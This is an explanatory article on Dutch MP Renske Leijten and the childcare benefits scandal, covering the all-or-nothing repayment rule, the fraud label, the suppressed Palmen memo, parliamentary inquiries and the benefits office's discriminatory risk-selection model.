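# Renske Leijten, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and discriminatory algorithms

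## Who Renske Leijten is and how childcare benefit became a trap

Renske Leijten (born 1979) is a Dutch politician of the Socialist Party (SP) who sat in the Dutch House of Representatives from November 2006 to July 2023. She is best known for helping to expose the childcare benefits scandal (*toeslagenaffaire*). For years the tax administration's benefits office (Toeslagen) wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and demanded back all the childcare benefit they had received, often tens of thousands of euros. Leijten pursued the case with Pieter Omtzigt, a Christian Democrat member of the House. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

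People now cite the scandal as a warning about algorithms in government because a self-learning model at the benefits office chose which applications officials examined by hand. But a strict reading of the benefits law, not the model, determined how much parents owed, and an administrative label denied them the usual forms of debt relief.

### From health care to the tax administration

Leijten entered the House at 27 and was for years the SP's spokesperson on health care. In her farewell letter, printed in the Tweede Kamer's *Afscheid van mevrouw Leijten (SP)*, she named a 2012 bill on forced care for elderly and disabled people as her best memory of lawmaking. She had objected that the bill would normalise sedating residents and tying them down, as understaffed homes already did. The state secretary, who had worked as a nursing-home doctor, took the bill back and rewrote it. At the same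 farewell, the Speaker recalled that Leijten had said in 2006, years before the scandal became known, that "all those checks lead to organised distrust."

In 2017 Leijten began covering finance, including the tax administration. In April 2021, three months after the cabinet fell, the House set up a standing committee on Digital Affairs, and Leijten became its first chair. An earlier temporary committee had found that members discussed digital technology piecemeal and so overlooked risks and values common to many policy fields, the Dutch trade magazine Computable reported at the time. Leijten later handed the chair to Roelien Kamminga of the liberal VVD and, according to Computable, stayed on as a member.

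On 1 July 2023 Leijten told the SP's party council that she was leaving the House, and she gave up her seat three days later. She called the political culture in The Hague "toxic" and "slow", according to DutchNews' *SP MP Renske Leijten quits “toxic and slow” political bubble*. The SP said, more gently, that almost 17 years was enough and that she wanted to organise people outside parliament. In her letter to the Speaker, Leijten wrote that a piece of her died with every progress report on compensation for the parents. She had kept assuring families that everyone was doing their best, while believing that sheer unwillingness and indifference stood in the way. In a newspaper interview published in January 2024, she dated the decision to February 2023 and said that nobody can function once frustration has taken over.

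### An advance, an estimate and a bill afterwards

Dutch parents pay for childcare, and the state refunds part of the cost if every parent in the family works, studies or follows a civic integration course. The refund covers between about a third and 96 per cent of the hourly price, depending on income and the number of children, up to a maximum price that the government sets each year. Parents pay the rest, called the own contribution.

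A parent applies for childcare benefit with an estimate of the year's income and hours of care. The benefits office pays an advance based on that estimate, either to the parent or directly to the childcare provider, and the parent contributes the rest of the provider's price. The office sets the final benefit later, once the actual income and hours are known. It then pays the parent any shortfall or recovers any excess.

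So an honest parent can end up in debt to the state by getting a raise or using fewer hours of childcare than planned. The government still runs publicity campaigns urging people to report changes early and avoid large repayments, according to a parliamentary paper in Officiële Bekendmakingen, the state's official publications. The scale leaves little room for individual attention. According to the service's own account, available from the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate, it paid about 5.14 billion euros in 720,000 childcare benefits in 2025, or roughly 7,100 euros each. The service describes a massive automated process, with manual work for whatever the process cannot handle.

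The sums are large for a family on low pay. In *Ketelaarlezing 2021*, a lecture at the National Archives, Leijten (2021) gave the example of a single mother of three who works in care, cleaning or security. Her monthly childcare benefit soon exceeds her wage. The benefit goes to the provider, so she cannot save it, and if the office later reclaims it, she has to find the money elsewhere. The general benefits law of 2005 had no hardship clause to let officials make an exception for her.

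### All or nothing

Recovering overpayments is normal, but the way the benefits office calculated them trapped parents who had paid only part of their own contribution to childcare costs. Under what became known as the all-or-nothing rule, these parents lost the benefit for the whole year, including the part for childcare that their children had received and the provider had billed.

Some of these parents did not know they owed a contribution. De Appelbloesem, a childminding agency in the town of Beilen, gave formal contracts to grandparents who had been minding their grandchildren informally, and claimed benefit in the parents' names without telling them that they had to pay the remainder. Investigators raided the agency in 2009, and its director went to prison for forgery and fraud. The tax administration then sought the money from the parents.

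The parents lost in court. Leijten told the archive audience that the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted the tax administration's reading of the law in 2009 and that this reading stood for ten years. Lower judges knew that a ruling in a parent's favour would be overturned on appeal, though in her view many also sided with the tax administration too quickly. In October 2019 the Council of State reversed its position and held that the benefits office had the power to weigh, case by case, whether a full repayment was proportionate. The Council apologised to the families in November 2021.

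Suppose, using invented figures, that a year of childcare costs 18,000 euros. The parent receives 15,000 euros in benefit and owes the remaining 3,000 euros as their own contribution, but pays only 2,700, leaving a shortfall of 300 euros.

| | All-or-nothing rule | Proportional rule |
|---|---|---|
| Costs actually paid | 17,700 euros | 17,700 euros |
| Benefit the parent may keep | 0 euros | 15,000 × 17,700 / 18,000 = 14,750 euros |
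| Repayment | 15,000 euros | 250 euros |

A proportional rule could also reclaim only the missing 300 euros, with a similar result. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the parent must repay 15,000 euros, fifty times the shortfall, and would owe the same amount if they had been only 3 euros short. The parent planned to spend 3,000 euros on childcare that year and ends up paying 17,700.

A missing document could have the same effect as a missed payment. As Leijten described it, a parent received a computer-generated letter that asked for proof at short notice but did not list the documents required. The parent sent in stacks of paper. The office asked again, said it had not received the documents and stopped the benefit. The parent could no longer pay the childcare provider, so the children stayed at home and the parent soon lost their job. The office then set the year's entitlement at zero and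 demanded repayment of the whole amount.

Responsibility for the rule is disputed. According to Leijten, the finance ministry and the tax administration held that officials had merely carried out the wishes of the House, whose members had called for tougher action after a gang arranged benefits for Bulgarian migrants who soon left the country. Leijten agreed that the House had wanted a hard line on fraud, but said it had never asked for all-or-nothing repayments. The dates support her, because the Bulgarian case became public in 2013, four years after the Council of State had accepted the rule.

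Her complaint that nobody told the House about the stricter reading seems only partly right. In November 2010 the House passed a motion to recover money from fraudulent agencies and spare parents who had acted in good faith, so members knew by then that such parents were paying. The minister replied that the law did not allow it. But the House did not know that the state's own lawyer had advised against putting the strict reading before the Council of State. Leijten said members learned of that advice only in 2020. The advice seems to have been more hedged than her summary suggests, because the lawyer called full repayment defensible but urged caution about individual circumstances.

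### The intent or gross negligence label

A debt of 15,000 euros need not ruin a family if the repayment terms are bearable. Under the tax administration's standard arrangement, debtors spent two years paying what they could spare above subsistence level, and the administration then treated the rest as uncollectable. For example, a parent who could spare 100 euros a month would have paid 2,400 euros, and the administration would not have pursued the other 12,600.

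Parents lost that arrangement if they were given the intent or gross negligence label (*opzet/grove schuld* in Dutch, or OGS), which marked them as having broken the rules on purpose or through extreme carelessness. Under a 2009 decision, such people lost their rights as debtors, but the tax administration had to establish the intent or negligence first. Officials skipped that step, according to Leijten. A small administrative error or one missing document was enough for the label, and no second official had to check the decision to apply it.

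An internal memorandum of 2016 went further and recommended applying the label automatically to anyone with a childcare benefit debt above 3,000 euros. The state secretary who released it in November 2020 could not say whether officials had followed it. Where they did, they would have treated a debt created by the all-or-nothing rule as evidence of guilt. The rule turned a shortfall of 300 euros into a debt of 15,000, which was enough for the parent to receive the label.

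Labelled parents first lost the payment plan. They also could not have any of the debt forgiven, so they could not enter a debt restructuring scheme. Staff turned them away at the counter and on the telephone, reasoning that fraudsters should not be told anything useful. Their objections went to the fraud team, which routinely rejected them. Leijten was angriest that parents nearly always disputed the amount when they should have disputed the accusation, and that nobody told them so.

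Leijten is a politician who had fought the tax administration for years, so her account is not neutral. However, she had sat on the parliamentary committee that questioned officials and ministers under oath, and she offered to trace each statement to a published document. An earlier advisory committee on the benefits office had also not examined the label. Its leader, Piet Hein Donner, a former head of the Council of State, told the House that he had assumed the usual legal protection was working.

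### How many parents

Official estimates of the scandal's size grew for years. The first compensation plans covered a few hundred parents from a single investigation, and the SP credits Leijten with refusing to accept a later limit of about 2,000. By the time the cabinet fell, the usual estimate was that about 26,000 parents had been wrongly accused between 2005 and 2019, and that figure still appears in many accounts.

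The official count is now much higher. Sandra Palmen, the state secretary in charge of the recovery, told the House in *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026) that the recovery organisation had recognised 43,753 parents as victims by 31 December 2025, 63 per cent of the 69,577 who had applied. Each recognised parent is entitled to at least 30,000 euros. The average award was about 40,400 euros, and 1,864 parents received more than 90,000. Only about 360 applicants were still waiting for a full assessment, but some 2,500 objections disputed whether the parent was a victim, so the count can still change.

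The two figures measure different things. The 26,000 were parents the state had accused of fraud. A parent can be recognised without having been labelled a fraudster. It can be enough that the office stopped the benefit without looking at the individual case, demanded far too many documents, never asked for a document it found missing, or cut the benefit over the slightest irregularity.

In June 2026, a public dispute arose over whether the higher figure was too high. The newspaper NRC reported, based on seven people closely involved in the assessments, that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents and that senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) summarises the report. Many of the disputed cases concern parents who, according to the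 tax administration, had never answered its letters. If the recovery organisation could not show that the letters had been sent, it could count the stopped benefit as an injustice.

In the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), Palmen rejected the report as incorrect and incomplete. She argued that the mailing records show only that a standard letter went out, not whether or how the parent replied. Assessors also did not record unanswered letters as a separate ground, so nobody can count these cases without repeating every assessment, which she refuses to do. This is a fair reason to distrust the figure of 20,000, but it is not evidence for a lower one, and it means the government cannot say how many of the 43,753 would pass a stricter test.

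The assessments also wrongly rejected victims. By March 2026 the recovery organisation had recognised 14,805 parents whom it had turned down at the first quick check, according to official answers published by the Eerste Kamer (2026). That is about a third of all recognised victims.

The awards to parents come to roughly 1.8 billion euros. The whole operation also pays for debt relief, further damages and support from municipalities, and by October 2026 its budget was heading towards 12 billion, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*. Palmen hopes to finish the operation by the end of 2027.

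These counts of parents don't include the children, who have their own compensation scheme. A court in The Hague has held the state liable for harm suffered by the children of one affected parent, in a case the children brought. The ruling appeared on 25 November 2026. Eight days later, three members of the House from different parties questioned the state secretary about it in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026).

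## How files, leaks and sworn testimony exposed the scandal

The few hundred parents in the first compensation plans all came from one investigation, which the tax administration called CAF 11. CAF stood for Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators, a team that managers set up in the summer of 2013 to catch people who organised large-scale benefit fraud. When the team suspected a childcare provider or childminding agency, the benefits office could stop payments to all of its clients and then search their papers for faults. Senior officials knew this could hit innocent parents. They spoke of an "80/20" approach, 80 per cent wrong and 20 per cent right, but a parliamentary committee found in the Tweede Kamer's *Ongekend onrecht* (2020) ("Unprecedented Injustice") that nobody had figures to back the ratio.

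In the CAF 11 case, investigators consulted the fiscal police and the public prosecutors and concluded that the agency had not committed fraud. The benefits office pursued the agency's clients anyway. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman published a report on 232 of these families and recommended apologies and compensation. Less than a month later the state secretary for finance, Eric Wiebes, told the House that nothing pointed to needless harm to the parents. Under oath in 2020, Wiebes called that answer idiotic.

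### Questions, files and informants

Leijten and Omtzigt compared what ministers told the House with what other people told them. Leijten said in the 2021 archive lecture that they had to play detective, using information from journalists, lawyers, parents and people inside the benefits office. People praised them for it, but Leijten thought it absurd that members of parliament had to do it at all.

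In May 2018 members of the House asked about the "intent or gross negligence" label, and Wiebes's successor, Menno Snel, replied in general terms. The SP then opened a hotline for parents whose childcare benefit had stopped and collected their accounts in a "black book", which Snel received on 28 August 2019. Several parents described the label and how it had affected them. Newspapers reported the story, and in October the House's finance committee demanded details. Only after that did officials explain the practice to Snel, who wrote on their memo that shivers ran down his spine. The government later estimated that 25,000 to 35,000 people had received the label between 2012 and 2019. In a sample, 94 per cent of the labels did not meet the standards of 2020.

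Parents' own files were another source. In the autumn of 2019 Leijten went with a group of parents to the tax office in Rotterdam, where they asked why the state had marked them as fraudsters and requested their files. The files came late and often with passages blacked out, but they contained enough for Leijten and two journalists, Pieter Klein of RTL Nieuws and Jan Kleinnijenhuis of Trouw, to start tracing the FSV, the tax administration's blacklist. When the ministry sent parents letters postponing their files in May 2020, Leijten and Omtzigt (2020), in *Vragen van de leden Leijten (SP) en Omtzigt (CDA)*, asked how many had received one and why. In January 2026, after Leijten and Omtzigt had both left the House, Trouw reported that the state was still unlawfully withholding information from parents, and members asked new questions about it, according to the Tweede Kamer (2026).

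In the spring of 2019, questions from RTL Nieuws and Trouw prompted the benefits office to re-examine the basis of the CAF 11 investigation, and the result changed Snel's mind about compensation. In July, Klein and Kleinnijenhuis also made a large freedom of information request. The ministry held the documents back until November, well past the legal deadline. Prime Minister Mark Rutte agreed to the delay after officials advised that a fine was preferable to early release.

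Farid Azarkan, a member of the House for the party DENK, gets less attention than he deserves in most accounts. According to the Tweede Kamer's record of Leijten's farewell, the Speaker said that Leijten, together with Omtzigt and Azarkan, had been the very first to stand up for the parents. That was generous, since one CAF 11 parent had beaten the tax administration at the Council of State in March 2017 and a lawyer was negotiating for others that spring.

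### The Palmen memo

The same court ruling, which the Council of State issued on 8 March 2017, prompted a document that could have ended the affair two years earlier. Sandra Palmen, a jurist, had become the benefits office's technical coordinator in September 2016 to improve its legal quality control. Two days after the ruling, she wrote that the office's conduct in CAF 11 had been blameworthy (*laakbaar*) and advised it to compensate the parents and change its procedures.

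The accountancy firm PwC later traced the memo's path for the finance ministry. According to its *Reconstructie en tijdlijn van het 'memo-Palmen'* (2021), a member of the management team first had one sentence changed. Palmen had written that nobody consulted her about the appeal and that she would have advised against it. The new sentence said only that a different choice could have prevented the damage.

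The managers discussed the memo on 14 March 2017, at an away day without fixed procedures. Nobody passed it to the team's secretary, so it never entered the archive, and it carried no date, sender or addressee. In response to its advice, the managers formed a working group, which talked to the lawyer of several parents about compensation. But the group insisted that parents first hand over proof of their entitlement, and demands for proof had caused much of the trouble. The lawyer suspended the talks in June. In the autumn of 2018 internal auditors searched a network drive for papers on CAF 11 and missed the memo because they searched only file and folder names.

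Palmen's memo resurfaced on 4 June 2019. That morning Snel learned that the CAF 11 investigation had been unsound and asked whether anyone had voiced doubts earlier. An official who knew Palmen contacted her, and she sent the memo the same day. On 5 June one employee asked another not to pass it on or save it in the ministry's document system. The employee who made the request later said this was to keep the reconstruction of the memo's path clean. On 7 June a briefing sheet that mentioned the memo was no longer in the set that officials were preparing for Snel. PwC found no clear explanation. An earlier draft of the sheet, which later proved important, stayed in the archive.

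In August 2020 Palmen sent the memo to the official who was gathering documents for the House's interrogation committee. The official left it out because the committee had asked only for papers that had reached a deputy director-general or higher. Members of the House later came across the reference in the old draft and asked for the memo by name. Leijten credits Omtzigt's persistence for this. The ministry released a partly blacked-out version on 20 October and gave the committee the whole text eight days later. The House as a whole did not receive it until 4 December, after the missing advice had been read aloud at a public hearing.

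Leijten counts three disappearances, in 2017, 2019 and 2020. In a 2021 debate recorded by the Tweede Kamer, she told the House that "mission cover-up" had almost succeeded. PwC gives a milder explanation, citing bad filing and narrow selection criteria. There is some support for this explanation for 2020, because the committee on which Leijten sat had set the threshold. But the two most senior officials responsible had received the briefing sheet that mentioned the memo, so they could have known it existed. For 2019, the request not to save the memo is undisputed, but the motive is unclear.

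PwC could not close that gap. One manager from 2017 refused to cooperate, one recipient of the memo was too ill for an interview, and Snel declined to let the researchers look at his private phone, which he said held no work correspondence. The researchers also denied at a House hearing that an interviewee had mentioned the word "blameworthy", then wrote to say that one had. In answers published by the Tweede Kamer, the government called the memo a very apt analysis and regretted that the benefits office had not followed it.

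Palmen testified before the interrogation committee in November 2020. Three years later she won a seat in the House for New Social Contract, the party Omtzigt had founded. In December 2024 she became state secretary for redress, in charge of compensating the parents whose case she had argued from inside the benefits office. She resigned with her party's ministers in August 2025, returned two weeks later as an independent, and still holds the post.

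### Ministers and officials under oath

The House set up the interrogation committee on 2 July 2020. A parliamentary interrogation is a lighter instrument than an enquête, and the House had used it only twice before. The committee could question witnesses in public under oath and could demand government documents on a few specified subjects. Its eight members came from across the House. Chris van Dam, a Christian Democrat, took the chair, and Leijten sat for the SP. (The Leijten who appears in the transcripts as a witness is someone else, a former secretary-general of the finance ministry.)

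The hearings ran from 16 to 26 November, and the committee published its report on 17 December. It held that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law and that parents had not stood a chance for years. It blamed all three branches of government:

- The cabinet and parliament had passed a rigid law with no way to make exceptions.
- The finance ministry had run childcare benefit as a mass process and branded parents as deliberate fraudsters, while the social affairs ministry, which was responsible for childcare policy, had performed far below standard.
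- The administrative courts had for years upheld a harsh practice that the law did not require.

The findings show only that ministers knew some of what was happening, while in the popular version they knew everything. Frans Weekers, the state secretary until early 2014, had started the tougher approach and had heard about high repayments, but testified that he did not know officials were stopping benefits for whole groups of parents. Lodewijk Asscher, the social affairs minister, received letters from affected parents and a warning from his own staff, but concentrated on a new funding system. Snel knew by June 2019 that officials had wrongly treated the CAF 11 parents as fraudsters, but let forced debt collection continue in similar cases until the House objected in November. In *Toespraak Chris van Dam bij de presentatie van het verslag* (Van Dam, 2020), the chair gave the main finding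 that ministers and top officials had had several chances to choose differently.

The committee also warned in *Ongekend onrecht* that its reconstruction might be incomplete and that it could not trust that it had received everything. It had demanded the finance ministry's papers by 1 September 2020. Six folders arrived that day, fourteen two weeks later, ten on 1 October and a last batch in November, just before the hearings began. A week before publication, it informally received copies of documents with a state secretary's handwritten notes, although it had asked for such notes in July. The prime minister's department cooperated willingly, but the papers it supplied carried none of Rutte's comments, and Rutte testified that nearly everything there happened orally.

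Events in 2026 have made that warning look well founded. In April the government disclosed a "data vault" at the tax administration that had stayed out of view for years. According to press reports cited in a Tweede Kamer paper, the accountancy firm BDO reported in July that the administration had repeatedly kept the vault from inquiry committees. The ministry denies bad faith. In the Tweede Kamer's *Hersteloperatie kinderopvangtoeslag*, DENK MP Doğukan Ergin spoke of 64 million documents and accused the state secretary of having known about the vault during an earlier debate on parents' files.

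### The cabinet resigns

Snel had already resigned in December 2019. After *Ongekend onrecht*, pressure shifted to the whole cabinet because the committee had blamed several ministries and two successive cabinets. On 15 January 2021, Rutte sent the House a 26-page response, Rijksoverheid's *Kamerbrief met reactie kabinet op rapport 'Ongekend onrecht'* (2021), which included a decision to pay affected parents a fixed sum quickly. His third cabinet resigned the same day, two months before a general election.

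Leijten thought the resignation also drew attention away from what was still missing. On 23 December, Omtzigt had sent the government 25 detailed questions about the Palmen memo. Many of the replies referred him to the answer to question 8, which Leijten called vague. According to her, the outgoing cabinet said it saw no need for further reconstructions and wanted to look ahead. But in the debate of 19 January, Rutte promised an independent investigation of the memo, which was assigned to PwC.

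### Campaigner and inquirer

Leijten had spent years accusing the tax administration before she helped to judge it, a history that would disqualify a judge in court. The committee's report lists her party's black book among the events that brought the label to light.

Unlike a court, however, the parliamentary committee had several members with an interest in the case, including Leijten. Van Dam's party and two others represented on the committee were in the cabinet under investigation, and the vice-chair belonged to Asscher's Labour Party. The House had also kept its own role out of the assignment, which suited every party that had once called for tougher action on fraud. But the witnesses spoke in public, and civil servants from three ministries could point out factual errors in the reconstruction before publication. The main findings therefore do not depend on Leijten's word.

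Leijten's cooperation with Omtzigt after the report is harder to defend as she describes it. In the lecture she said that they agreed in December 2020 to keep pursuing the memo. As a committee member she could not put written questions to the government, but Omtzigt could. She said she was by then allowed to share what she had heard or read in confidence, because everything would become public after the final report. In fact, the committee opened part of its archive the day after publication but kept another part confidential and asked the House to respect that. The memo had been public since 4 December, so Omtzigt could have written his questions without any confidential material. Leijten's account does not establish that she passed on papers from the closed part, but her reason would not have justified sharing them.

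### The parliamentary enquête

The House followed the interrogation with a parliamentary enquête, its most powerful form of inquiry, into fraud policy and public services across several agencies. The enquête began with a motion by Lilian Marijnissen, then leader of Leijten's party, the SP, and others, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Voorstel tot instelling tijdelijke commissie Fraudebeleid en Dienstverlening* (2021). This does not establish that Leijten was personally involved, and she had been out of the House for almost eight months when the committee reported.

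The committee, which the House formally set up in February 2022, presented "Blind voor mens en recht" ("Blind to People and the Law") on 26 February 2024. Its chair, Michiel van Nispen, also from the SP, opened his speech with the words of a mother whom the tax administration had ordered to repay 125,000 euros (Van Nispen, 2024, *Speech Michiel van Nispen*). According to *Motie van het lid Van Baarle* (Van Baarle, 2024), the committee concluded that the state had violated the rights to privacy and equal treatment when it used personal data to fight fraud, and that agencies had singled out some groups more often as possible fraudsters.

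Two months later a broad majority of the House endorsed the analysis, conclusions and recommendations through a motion, *Motie van het lid Stultiens c.s.* (Stultiens, 2024). The motion left room for further political choices on recommendations that cost money or only sketched a direction. By January 2025 Stultiens was complaining in another motion, *Motie van het lid Stultiens c.s.* (Stultiens, 2025), that the cabinet had postponed some recommendations, was studying others and refused to carry out the rest for now.

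### Harsh laws or bad officials

Leijten listed many causes for the archive audience, starting with distrust. She said the state treats people who need care, income support or benefits as suspects who must prove their entitlement, and assumes that anyone unsuccessful chose to be. Governments then cut public services because they believed computers could easily replace staff. They split the work into separate processes and judged employees on output, and employees who saw abuses were afraid to report them or had given up trying. Policymakers no longer meet the working poor, Leijten said, and write in jargon that excludes them.

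In his book *Zo hadden we het niet bedoeld* ("That's Not How We Meant It"), the journalist Jesse Frederik argued that harsh legislation and political demands explain more of the scandal than rogue officials do. Leijten called this unbalanced and said it fitted the ministry's own defence perfectly. She reasoned that the cabinet would not have resigned and judges would not have apologised if officials had merely done what the House wanted.

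That reply is weak, because a cabinet can also resign over bad laws. The committee's findings give Frederik considerable support. The Council of State had advised a hardship clause in 2004. The cabinet refused, arguing that the benefits office had to run like a machine, and the House considered adding the clause but never voted on it. The 2010 coalition agreement set a target of 180 million euros for fighting social security fraud, according to *Motie van het lid Van Baarle c.s* (Van Baarle, Dijk and Kostić, 2025), which drew on the parliamentary inquiry. From 2013 the benefits office received 25 million euros for extra checks and had to recover the money every year by reducing wrongful payments.

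In 2014, tax officials proposed a more lenient rule under which parents who had not paid their own contribution would repay only that amount, but the social affairs ministry did not want to change the existing rule.

But no law required the benefits office to stop payments to whole groups of parents without looking at each case, or to assume intent without evidence. The Council of State condemned the way the office had stopped payments to the group in CAF 11. Leijten added that the office withheld telephone notes from the courts that would have shown parents asking for help. Even the all-or-nothing rule began as the office's own choice. The law and the politics largely explain why the debts were so large and lasted so long, but not why officials kept treating the CAF 11 parents as suspects after investigators had found no fraud at the agency.

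Documents can show who received a warning and when, but they are much less useful for establishing what a minister understood or why a warning went no further. In 2015, for example, the tax administration's leadership noted that it should tell its political superiors about the "80/20" dilemma. The item stayed on the action list for a long time, then disappeared with no record of what anyone had done about it. Wiebes testified that he could not remember being told. He may have been telling the truth, but without a written record, his sworn testimony could not establish whether anyone had told him. The hearings could also establish little about the risk classification model, because the House had left risk profiles and blacklists out of the committee's assignment.

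## What the records of the risk model and the blacklist show

In November 2021, ten months after the cabinet resigned, the House received its first detailed account of how the benefits office picked applications for checking. On 26 October, Amnesty International had published a report on algorithmic discrimination in the scandal. In a budget debate the next day, Leijten asked the government to make the risk selection system public before the debate's second round. Alexandra van Huffelen, the state secretary responsible for benefits, replied that one day was not enough time.

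On 23 November Trouw and RTL Nieuws reported new information about the model, including its use of applicants' income. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Vragenuur*, the transcript of that afternoon's question hour, Leijten wanted the finance minister to answer, but Van Huffelen came instead. Leijten declined to debate with her and listed the documents she wanted, starting with the model's data protection impact assessment. Van Huffelen sent the assessment on 26 November with more than seventy other documents, mostly work instructions and descriptions of data sources. The Ministerie van Financiën explained that she could not promise the set was complete, because staff had kept most of these papers outside the central archives.

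Leijten complained that the ministry had withheld the key figures for two years. It had compiled them in late 2019 for Donner's advisory committee. Officials briefed members of the House on the model in July 2020, and the ministry released the figures under the freedom of information act in November 2020 and January 2021. They were therefore already public when Leijten complained, though members had to know where to look for them.

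### How the model chose applications

The office used the model for rent benefit and childcare benefit from April 2013 to November 2019. To build it, staff gathered thousands of applications that officials had checked by hand and judged correct or incorrect. They also proposed indicators, such as income, benefit debts, the number of children, whether the applicant had a partner, and the distance between home and childcare. The software then calculated which values were more common in incorrect applications. It set thresholds, such as a distance of more than 10 kilometres, and gave the most predictive indicators the most weight. It also weighed indicators in combination. Knowing that two people were registered at one address meant little without the number of children, because they might be two adults or a parent and a child.

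Every month, just before payment, the model gave each pending application a score from 0 to 1. The average was 0.05, and more than 90 per cent scored below 0.2. The office sent its staff as many of the highest-scoring applications as they had time to check. It left out applications in which nothing had changed, and those that officials had recently checked or were already reviewing after an objection.

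The staff who did the checks saw a citizen service number (the personal number the Dutch state gives every resident) but not the score or the reason for the selection. They tested the application against the law and asked for documents if something seemed wrong. The model never decided whether anyone was entitled to benefit, but selection delayed payments even for people whose papers were in order. New applicants could wait one month, sometimes several, for their first payment, and existing recipients had to wait for any increase they had requested.

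The training examples were a serious weakness. An application counted as incorrect if an official had judged it so, and until late 2019 a missing document or a small unpaid contribution could be enough for that judgment. The model therefore predicted who would fail a check under harsh rules, whether or not they were cheating. According to a second letter from the Ministerie van Financiën, sent on 8 December 2021, nobody established beforehand why an indicator was associated with errors. For example, officials found more errors among parents who paid a small contribution of their own, so a small contribution often raised the score. Parents on low incomes pay the smallest contributions by law.

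Earlier selections also influenced the model's training. Some of the first examples came from the predecessor of the FSV blacklist, and later ones included applications that the model itself had picked. Staff added some randomly chosen applications, which should have reduced the effect. In the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2020), Christian Democrat members described the danger when they asked about a tax rule that used nationality. They wrote that extra checks always produce more corrections, so the selection becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy.

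### Dutch nationality: yes or no

One indicator recorded whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Not having it raised the score by an amount that depended on the other indicators. In November 2021 the ministry said staff had included the indicator because the Bulgarian fraud case came up while they were developing the model and because, in their experience, people without Dutch nationality had more trouble with applications and made more mistakes. Seven months later a new state secretary, Aukje de Vries, told the House that nobody could trace the reason, because staff had not recorded why they chose any indicator (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Azarkan (DENK) aan de Staatssecretarissen van Financiën*, 2022). The ministry's earlier explanation was presumably a reconstruction after the fact.

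The deputy ombudsman had questioned the indicator as early as 2013. After hearing the office's explanation, he concluded that the risk rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in effect. The office removed the indicator from the childcare model in October 2018 because it no longer predicted much. It removed the indicator from the rent benefit model after April 2019.

A parent with Dutch and Moroccan nationality received the same "yes" as one with only Dutch nationality, so dual nationality did not raise a parent's score, as is often wrongly claimed. The confusion is understandable, because the tax administration did misuse second nationalities elsewhere. It kept them on file without needing them, and in May 2018 its systems still held those of 1.4 million people, according to Computable. A separate selection rule for income tax used second nationality between 2012 and 2015 and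 picked out about 11,000 people. Parents also found puzzling entries in their files. In February 2021, Leijten told the House about a Dutch mother, born in Rotterdam, whose file gave her first nationality as Turkish (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van een notaoverleg*, 2021).

The Data Protection Authority had started investigating after a tip in April 2017. In July 2020 it reported three violations in the handling of childcare benefit, and in November 2021 it fined the finance minister 2.75 million euros for them. The periods below come from the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021).

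| What the office did | Period covered by the fine | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the second nationality of Dutch citizens on file | January 2016 to June 2020 | Unlawful |
| Used Dutch nationality, yes or no, in the risk model | March 2016 to October 2018 | Unlawful and discriminatory |
| Used nationality to investigate organised fraud | January 2016 to February 2019 | Unlawful and discriminatory |

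The authority did not hold that nationality is always irrelevant to benefits. A foreign parent's entitlement can depend on lawful residence, so the office had a legitimate reason to check residence status, but it used a cruder test. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2023) describes the authority's proposed alternative, an indicator that would give the same "yes" to Dutch citizens, EU citizens registered in a Dutch municipality and other foreigners with a valid residence permit.

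Leijten objected that the authority had looked only at nationality, although the office had also selected people by income and family size. She was right about the scope of the investigation, but the EU's non-discrimination directives do not protect people against disadvantage because of their income, as Weerts and colleagues point out.

### Who the model selected

In April 2022 the government published figures on the people officials had checked because of the model. According to the *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, there were about 79,000 of them between 2014 and 2019. Officials carried out some 92,000 checks, 66,000 for rent benefit and 26,000 for childcare benefit.

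In childcare benefit, 21 per cent of those selected did not have Dutch nationality, against 4 per cent of all recipients. To compare the chances of selection, divide each group's share of the selected by its share of the recipients, and then divide the result for non-Dutch people by the result for Dutch people:

(0.21 / 0.04) / (0.79 / 0.96) = 5.25 / 0.82 ≈ 6.4

Non-Dutch recipients were thus about 6.4 times as likely to face a check. Because the published percentages are rounded, the true figure could be between about 5.5 and 7.5. The same calculation gives about 6 for rent benefit, where the shares were 31 and 7 per cent.

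This ratio does not isolate the effect of nationality, because the selected parents differed from other recipients in many other ways. Their average income was 14,948 euros, against 38,485 for all recipients, and 23 per cent had a partner, against 86 per cent. If non-Dutch parents more often had low incomes or lived alone, the model would have selected them more often even without asking about nationality. The government argued that changing one characteristic of a selected person would probably not have taken them out of the highest risk group. That may be true of most, but the government inferred it from averages. It may not hold for someone just above the cut-off, whom a "no" on nationality could have put in that group.

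An older set of figures, which Leijten quoted in the question hour, contains a better clue. In late 2019 officials listed the 1,000 highest childcare scores from a random month of that year, some time after the nationality indicator had been removed from the childcare model.

| Share of applicants | 1,000 highest scores | All others |
|---|---|---|
| Without Dutch nationality | 21.2% | 4.5% |
| Family income under 20,000 euros | 82.3% | 7.3% |
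| Single | 86.9% | 14.0% |
| At least 200 hours of day care | 34.7% | 1.2% |

Non-Dutch applicants were still heavily overrepresented. The comparison is rough because high scores are not the same as actual checks, but it suggests that other indicators flagged many of the same people.

One of these indicators was the "age of citizen number", meaning the time since the applicant's citizen service number had become active. According to the impact assessment, its purpose was to determine how long someone had been in the Netherlands, which made it a proxy for origin. Half of the selected childcare applicants had held their number for two years or less, while the median for all recipients was 28 years. The ministry had given this indicator no particular attention in its earlier letters. It informed the Data Protection Authority on 20 April 2022, the day before it told the House.

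Leijten told the House that 82.3 per cent of the highest-scoring group earned less than 20,000 euros and that almost 90 per cent were single, and the table supports this. Van Huffelen answered that, as far as she knew, the model had not selected people for being single, but that she would check. Her letter three days later listed "partner or single" among the indicators.

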